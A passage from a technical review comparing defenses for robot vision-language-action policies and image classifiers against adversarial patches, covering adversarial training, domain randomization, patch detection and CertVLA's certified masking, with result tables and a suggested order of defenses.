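5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same patch for a limited number of rounds, then discard it and start again from new noise.

Step 4 needs a correct action for the scene with the patch. In imitation learning, the recorded action works, because a patch that hides nothing important doesn't change what the robot should do. Reinforcement learning uses the reward instead. Recorded images never show the views a robot gets after a patch has pushed it off course, but a simulator can supply them.

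If training never restarts the patch, the policy may learn to ignore just one pattern. If it restarts the patch every few steps, the patches stay close to noise, and the training is little better than training on random patches. Rao and colleagues made a new patch for every image, using 25 steps each time.

Training on patches made for individual images also helped against a single patch designed to work on many images. When Rao and colleagues searched for one patch to use on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the patch caused errors on 74.8% of the images for an ordinary classifier and 9.1% for their best adversarially trained classifier.

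The search can also choose the patch's position. After each step, Rao and colleagues tried moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and kept the move that raised the loss most. This takes five times as many forward passes through the network as leaving the patch in place, while trying one random direction takes twice as many.

The patch search takes most of the computation. With 25 steps, the network processes each patched image about 26 times and each clean image once, so training takes roughly 13 times as much computation as usual. That is a lot for a VLA, which is one reason to train only its visual encoder, as Xu and colleagues did to defend against EDPA.

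Several signs suggest that the training has gone wrong:

- The policy copes with the patches from its own training, but a search from new starting points finds harmful ones quickly.
- A longer search does much more harm. For one of the adversarially trained classifiers, the error rate was 16.4% after 10 steps of search and 57.2% after 1,000.
- Patches made for an earlier version of the policy start working again.
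- Success without a patch falls. This cost varies a lot between studies, so it needs measuring each time.
- The policy stops improving because the attack has made the task impossible, for instance by covering the object the robot has to pick up.

### Random and optimized patches in classifier training

None of the robot-arm studies trained a comparison policy on random patches, so they can't show whether optimizing the training patches is worth the computation. Rao and colleagues made this comparison with small classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. The patch covered about 6% of the image and had to stay near the edge. They ran a new attack on each classifier, with up to 1,000 steps and 33 starting points per image, and let the search move the patch. The table gives error rates.

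| Training | CIFAR-10, no patch | CIFAR-10, attacked | Traffic signs, no patch | Traffic signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Random patches, random places | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Optimized patches, one fixed place | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| Optimized patches, random places | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Optimized patches and places | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

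Optimizing the content of randomly placed patches cut the error rate under attack from 79.9% to 16.4% on traffic signs and from 99.9% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10. This is the most direct evidence available that random patches are a poor substitute for optimized ones. Random patches still lowered the error on traffic signs by 19 percentage points, more than optimized patches that always appeared in the same place, so random placement matters too.

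A weak attack would have hidden most of this difference. After 10 steps of search with the patch in a random place, the CIFAR-10 classifier trained on random patches misclassified 54.7% of images, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 97.5% and 100.0%, so training on random patches mainly made a harmful patch take longer to find.

The best way to use a fixed amount of computation is unclear. Doubling the training search from 25 to 50 steps, with patches in random places, lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 63.3% to 35.7% but raised it on traffic signs from 16.4% to 20.0%. With the same 50 forward passes, also optimizing the patch's position did worse than random placement on CIFAR-10, but the form of position search that needs less computation did better on traffic signs.

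The attacker in these tests could make a different patch for every image, but an attacker using printed patches can't do that to a moving robot. Rao and colleagues don't report how the classifiers trained on random patches performed against a single patch used on every image. Training on random patches might do better in that test.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether training on one shape of attack protects against others. They trained on images with a rectangle added, placing it where a plain gray one did the most harm and then optimizing the pattern inside it. They tested against other attacks, including stickers on stop signs and square patches on photographs of faces. They simulated all the attacks digitally.

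One of the methods compared is randomized smoothing, a form of random training. The classifier trains on images with random noise, and at test time it takes a vote over 1,000 noisy copies of each image. The table gives each method's accuracy under attack with the best settings found for it.

| Training | Stop-sign stickers | Faces, patch over 10% | Faces, patch over 20% | Faces, patch over 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
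| Ordinary | 25.0% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Random noise, with voting | 62.5% | 36.3% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| Adversarial, small changes to every pixel | 42.5% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Adversarial, rectangles | 90.5% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 24.2% |

Training on rectangles also protected well against attacks of other shapes. For faces, the training rectangles covered about 10% of the image, and the protection lasted until attack patches were about twice that size, then mostly disappeared. Adversarial training against small changes to every pixel protected much less, so the attack used in training has to resemble the expected one in form. The stop sign result comes from only 40 images. Rectangle training also lowered accuracy on a wider set of normal traffic signs from 98.7% to 92.5%.

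Wu and colleagues didn't train on random rectangles, so their results alone can't show whether the benefit came from optimization or just from practice with partly covered images. Together with the comparison by Rao and colleagues, though, their results were good early evidence for training on optimized patches. The later VLA results partly support this. Training on EDPA patches helped against other patch attacks but did very little against a patch aimed at the model's attention.

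### Between random scenes and the worst case

Some methods search for difficult training scenes, but not for the worst possible ones. In *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), Mehta, Diaz and colleagues trained a set of small policies to choose the simulator's settings. These policies earn a reward when a classifier can distinguish the robot's behavior in the chosen scene from its behavior in the default one. Scenes that change the robot's behavior are usually the ones it hasn't mastered, so it practices them more often.

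In a simulated moon landing, only engine strength was randomized, from 8 to 20, and landing was hardest with weak engines. A policy trained on uniformly random strengths still failed with weak engines, while one trained by learning which strengths to practice on did nearly as well as one trained only on strengths from 8 to 11. On two real robot arms, with 125 trials per method and setting, the learned approach matched or beat uniform randomization, and its results varied less.

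Searching for difficult scenes can also produce scenes that are too difficult. When Mehta and colleagues let the engine strength fall to 6, where landing is nearly impossible, the method kept choosing such scenes and the resulting policy was poor. Patches that cover the target object could harm adversarial training in the same way.

*Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) compared random and adversarial changes to physical parameters such as mass and friction. Every parameter stayed between 50% and 150% of its normal value. The adversarial version drew random values, then shifted them in the direction that made the policy's motor commands larger, which can make a robot unstable.

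Both kinds of training made simulated robots much more robust than training without changes. The adversarially trained robots tended to earn somewhat more reward, but Mandlekar and colleagues concluded that it wasn't clear whether choosing the physics adversarially helped substantially. Training was also unreliable. The researchers had to introduce the changes gradually, and they compared only the best of 15 agents of each kind.

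A small difference is expected with only a few parameters, because random draws cover most of the harmful combinations. The attack may also have been weak, since it aimed to produce large motor commands instead of falls. Later studies of walking robots, which used learned attackers, found a much larger gap between random and adversarial training.

Another problem is that a policy trained alongside a single learning adversary can adapt too closely to that adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary produces wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops or comes from the south. They therefore trained robots against several adversaries, choosing one at random for each attempt. Each adversary could add a limited amount to the robot's motor commands.

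Robots trained against a single adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Those adversaries had learned to disturb other robots, so even transferred attacks exposed this weakness. Robots trained against three adversaries generally still did well against adversaries from other runs. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how they would do against an adaptive attack.

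Vinitsky and colleagues also compared these robots with ones trained using domain randomization, testing both on new combinations of friction for different body parts. The table gives average reward.

| Simulated robot | No changes in training | Domain randomization | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half Cheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
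| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Domain randomization did best on Hopper and Ant, and training against adversaries did best on Half Cheetah, where randomization used the poorly chosen friction range described earlier. Randomization had an advantage in this test because it varied friction and mass directly, while the adversaries could only disturb the motors. For natural changes in physics that a designer can name, randomization with sensible ranges is hard to outperform. Vinitsky and colleagues didn't run the adversaries against the randomized robots, so the table doesn't show which training method works better under attack.

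None of these methods searches over the thousands of colors in a patch. The most useful idea for defending against patches is the population, which here means training against several patches from different searches at the same time, so that the policy can't specialize in one.

### VLA defenses tested on sampled perturbations

Two recent papers on defenses for VLAs describe their methods in terms of attacks and worst cases, but neither reports a test against an optimized patch. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) optimizes some of its training perturbations. It searches for the small changes to the recorded actions that raise the policy's loss the most, then trains the policy on both the original and the changed actions. This prepares the policy for errors in movement, which are a serious weakness. Noise of 2.5% of the largest allowed action reduced π0's success to 52.4%, and noise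 of 5% made it fail completely.

For camera images and instructions, the training penalizes any change in the policy's actions when the input changes but its meaning doesn't. An algorithm tracks which type of perturbation does the most harm and trains on that type more often. Choosing among a short list of types is closer to Active Domain Randomization than to a patch search.

The test averages success over 17 perturbations. Those affecting the images include noise, blur, dead pixels, color changes, rotation, shifts, lighting and irrelevant objects. On LIBERO, the training raised average success by 12.6 percentage points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA. On a real arm with four types of perturbation, it beat π0 by 65.6 points when both had 25 demonstrations, and by 30 points with 100. These are large gains in robustness to natural variation and motor errors. It is unknown how the policy would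 do against a patch designed to attack it, but anyone could test this because Guo and colleagues have published their code.

*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) draws all its training perturbations at random. Training starts with corrupted instructions and moves on to images corrupted with random patches, noise, rotations and shifts, among other changes, with the severity rising in stages. A final stage uses only clean data to restore precision that the policy may have lost while learning to ignore disturbances.

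Xie and colleagues tested 28 types of perturbation and kept some of them out of training.

| Policy | Largest gain, types used in training | Largest gain, new types |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 12.6 points | 7.8 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14.5 points | 13.8 points |
| π0 | 16.5 points | 5.6 points |

Holding some disturbance types out of training is good practice, and the gains on those types suggest that the policies learned something more general than how to handle the types they trained on. But "adversarial" in this study refers to misleading text added to instructions and to the probability of disturbing a training example. None of the 16 visual types is a pattern optimized against the policy, and the classifier results above give reason to doubt that training with random patches would help much against such a pattern.

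The final stage on clean data may also help adversarial training, which is often criticized for reducing precision. That stage could also remove some of the protection, so the policy has to be tested against the attack afterward.

### Finding the patch and covering it

A defender can also leave the policy unchanged and try to remove the patch from its images. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for image areas that hold the model's attention for a long time and aren't part of the robot. It tries nine edits on each suspicious area, such as filling it with gray or blurring it, and prefers the edit that draws attention away from the area and leaves the model more certain about its next action.

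The test included an unusually good random control, the same patch with its pixels shuffled. OpenVLA succeeded in 68.8% of attempts with no patch, 69.6% with the shuffled patch and 0% with the original. The patches lay on the background, so they hid little. All of the harm came from the optimized arrangement of the pixels. With the defense, OpenVLA succeeded 52.9% of the time.

The defense also cut success with the shuffled patch on the Long suite from 43.3% to 18.3%, probably because it covered things the robot needed to see. On another VLA, NORA, it raised success under attack only from 37.1% to 40.1%. It increased the average time per action from 265 to 549 milliseconds, and every twentieth action took almost six seconds.

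Zhu and colleagues made the patches before adding the defense. An attacker who knew about the defense could search for a patch that misleads the policy without holding its attention, or one that makes the defense cover the target object. Any defense that must first locate the patch is vulnerable to this kind of attack.

### A proof based on covering masks

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, avoid having to find the patch. Their method covers part of the image with a square mask and repeats this for a fixed grid of positions, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. For masks M pixels wide, placed s pixels apart, this works for every patch up to P pixels wide if:

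P ≤ M − s + 1

For example, masks 75 pixels wide, placed every 38 pixels, can hide any patch up to 38 pixels wide. A 224 × 224 pixel image needs 25 of them.

The robot still doesn't know which mask hides the patch, so CertVLA checks each candidate action with a second mask:

1. Cover the image with mask i and record the policy's action, Aᵢ.
2. Add each mask j in turn and record the new action, Aᵢⱼ.
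3. Accept Aᵢ if none of the second masks changes it much more than it would in a normal scene.
4. Otherwise, repeat with the next mask i.

The condition in step 3 is:

max over j of d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) / (Qᵢⱼ + ε) ≤ τ

Here d is the average difference between two actions, scaled by the range of each movement, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Qᵢⱼ is the 95th percentile of the difference that the same two masks produce in normal scenes. Dividing by Qᵢⱼ adjusts for some masks hiding more important things than others. The tolerance τ is the same for all masks.

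The proof relies on one of the second masks, say j*, hiding the whole patch. The action Aᵢⱼ* is therefore identical to the one the policy would choose with the same two masks and no patch. If Aᵢ passes the check, it must be close to that action. The proof doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or how the attacker made it, so it also covers adaptive attacks. It also holds if the patch moves between decisions.

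If every decision in an attempt passes, the whole attempt is certified. The proof has several limits:

- The altered area has to be a single connected region that fits under one mask in each protected camera view. Two separate patches fall outside the proof, and so does a small patch that looks large because the camera is close to it.
- It guarantees that the actions are close to those from masked, patch-free images, but not that the robot completes its task. For that, Lu, Peng and colleagues have to assume that actions within the tolerance always lead to success. Small errors can add up over an attempt, so this assumption needs testing for each robot and task.
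- It says nothing about decisions that fail the check. CertVLA then carries out the best candidate it has found, without a guarantee.
- It doesn't guarantee that decisions will pass. An attacker may be unable to get a bad action certified but still able to make the check fail.

Because of the last limit, a certified success rate measured with one set of patches isn't a lower bound for all patches. A different patch could cause more checks to fail.

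Lu, Peng and colleagues tested CertVLA on LIBERO with patches and object textures from existing attacks. The table gives averages over the four suites. "Certified" counts only successful attempts in which every decision passed.

| Policy | Patch, success | Patch, certified | Texture, success | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, trained with masks | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
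| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

These are high success rates for policies that similar attacks can defeat most of the time. But OpenVLA with the defense completed 88% of Long tasks under the patch attack, while in other studies the ordinary version completes only about half of them without a patch. The extra training may therefore have improved the policy in general, and the comparison doesn't include that policy without the defense.

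Random covering becomes useful in that extra training. CertVLA works only if the policy still acts sensibly when masks hide two parts of its view, so Lu, Peng and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on images with two masks, which is close to cutout augmentation. Such training alone gives no guarantee against an optimized patch, and the classifiers trained on random patches did badly against one. But combined with a check that is certain to hide the patch, the policy's ability to act with parts of its view masked supports a proof of robustness.

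In the real-robot test, a robot arm running π0.5 attempted a pick-and-place task ten times in each condition. It succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with one, and six times with the patch and the defense. Three of those six successes were certified. With so few attempts, the improvement from four to six could easily be chance, so the evidence that CertVLA works on a physical robot is still weak.

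Lu, Peng and colleagues calibrated τ so that an attempt with no attack has at least a 50% chance of passing every check. Up to half of such attempts may therefore lose their certificate, even if the robot completes the task. A larger τ would certify more attempts but allow larger differences between actions. A designer also has to decide what the robot should do after a failed check. Stopping is safer than carrying out an uncertified action, but it gives an attacker an easy way to halt the robot.

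This checking takes a lot of computation. With K masks, each decision requires K + 2 runs of the policy if the first candidate passes, and up to 1 + K + K² if none does. That means 27 to 651 runs for 25 masks, and 66 to 4,161 for the 64 masks that Lu, Peng and colleagues also tested. At the 265 milliseconds per run that Zhu and colleagues measured for OpenVLA, even 27 sequential runs would take about seven seconds. Running several masks in parallel helps, as does using a policy that plans many movements at once, but the method may still be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

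Using fewer masks would take less computation, but each would have to be larger to cover the same patch, and larger masks hide more of the scene. In the tests, success fell as the masks grew and when the method had to cover larger patches.

### An order of choices

Randomization for natural variation comes first, because ordinary changes, such as a moved lamp, can make a policy fail without any attack. For VLAs, Fei and colleagues found that changes in the camera view and in the robot's starting pose did the most damage, so varying these deserves more attention than adding more wall textures. It makes sense to include images with covered areas at this stage, both to prepare the policy for ordinary obstructions and in case it later needs masks.

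What to do next depends on what an attacker could change. If the attack has only a few settings, as with a lamp or a known type of sensor interference, more random training may be enough, but a search over those settings should confirm it. For patches and textures, the designer should first attack the randomized policy with a new EOT search and compare the result with a random control, which gives a baseline for judging any defense.

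If optimized patterns do much more harm than random ones, adversarial training is usually the next step. It adds no delay at run time and can help against patterns too large or scattered to mask. The training patches should vary in size and position, come from more than one search method, and often lie near the objects the robot handles. Comparing the result with a matching policy trained on random patches, as described earlier, will show whether the optimization was worth the extra effort.

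Masks suit slow tasks in which a wrong movement would be harmful and the size of the patch is realistically limited. They can be combined with adversarial training, but training then has to include patches, masks, and both together. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on a robot.

The new attack has to target the complete system, including any masks and safety rules. If the system uses masks, the designer needs one search for patches that make the robot fail its task and another for patches that make the check fail. If either search succeeds, the designer can add the new patches to the training data, and the next test needs another new search. The designer should also repeat the tests without a patch after each round, since a defense that makes the robot fail more often in normal use may do more harm than the attacks it prevents.
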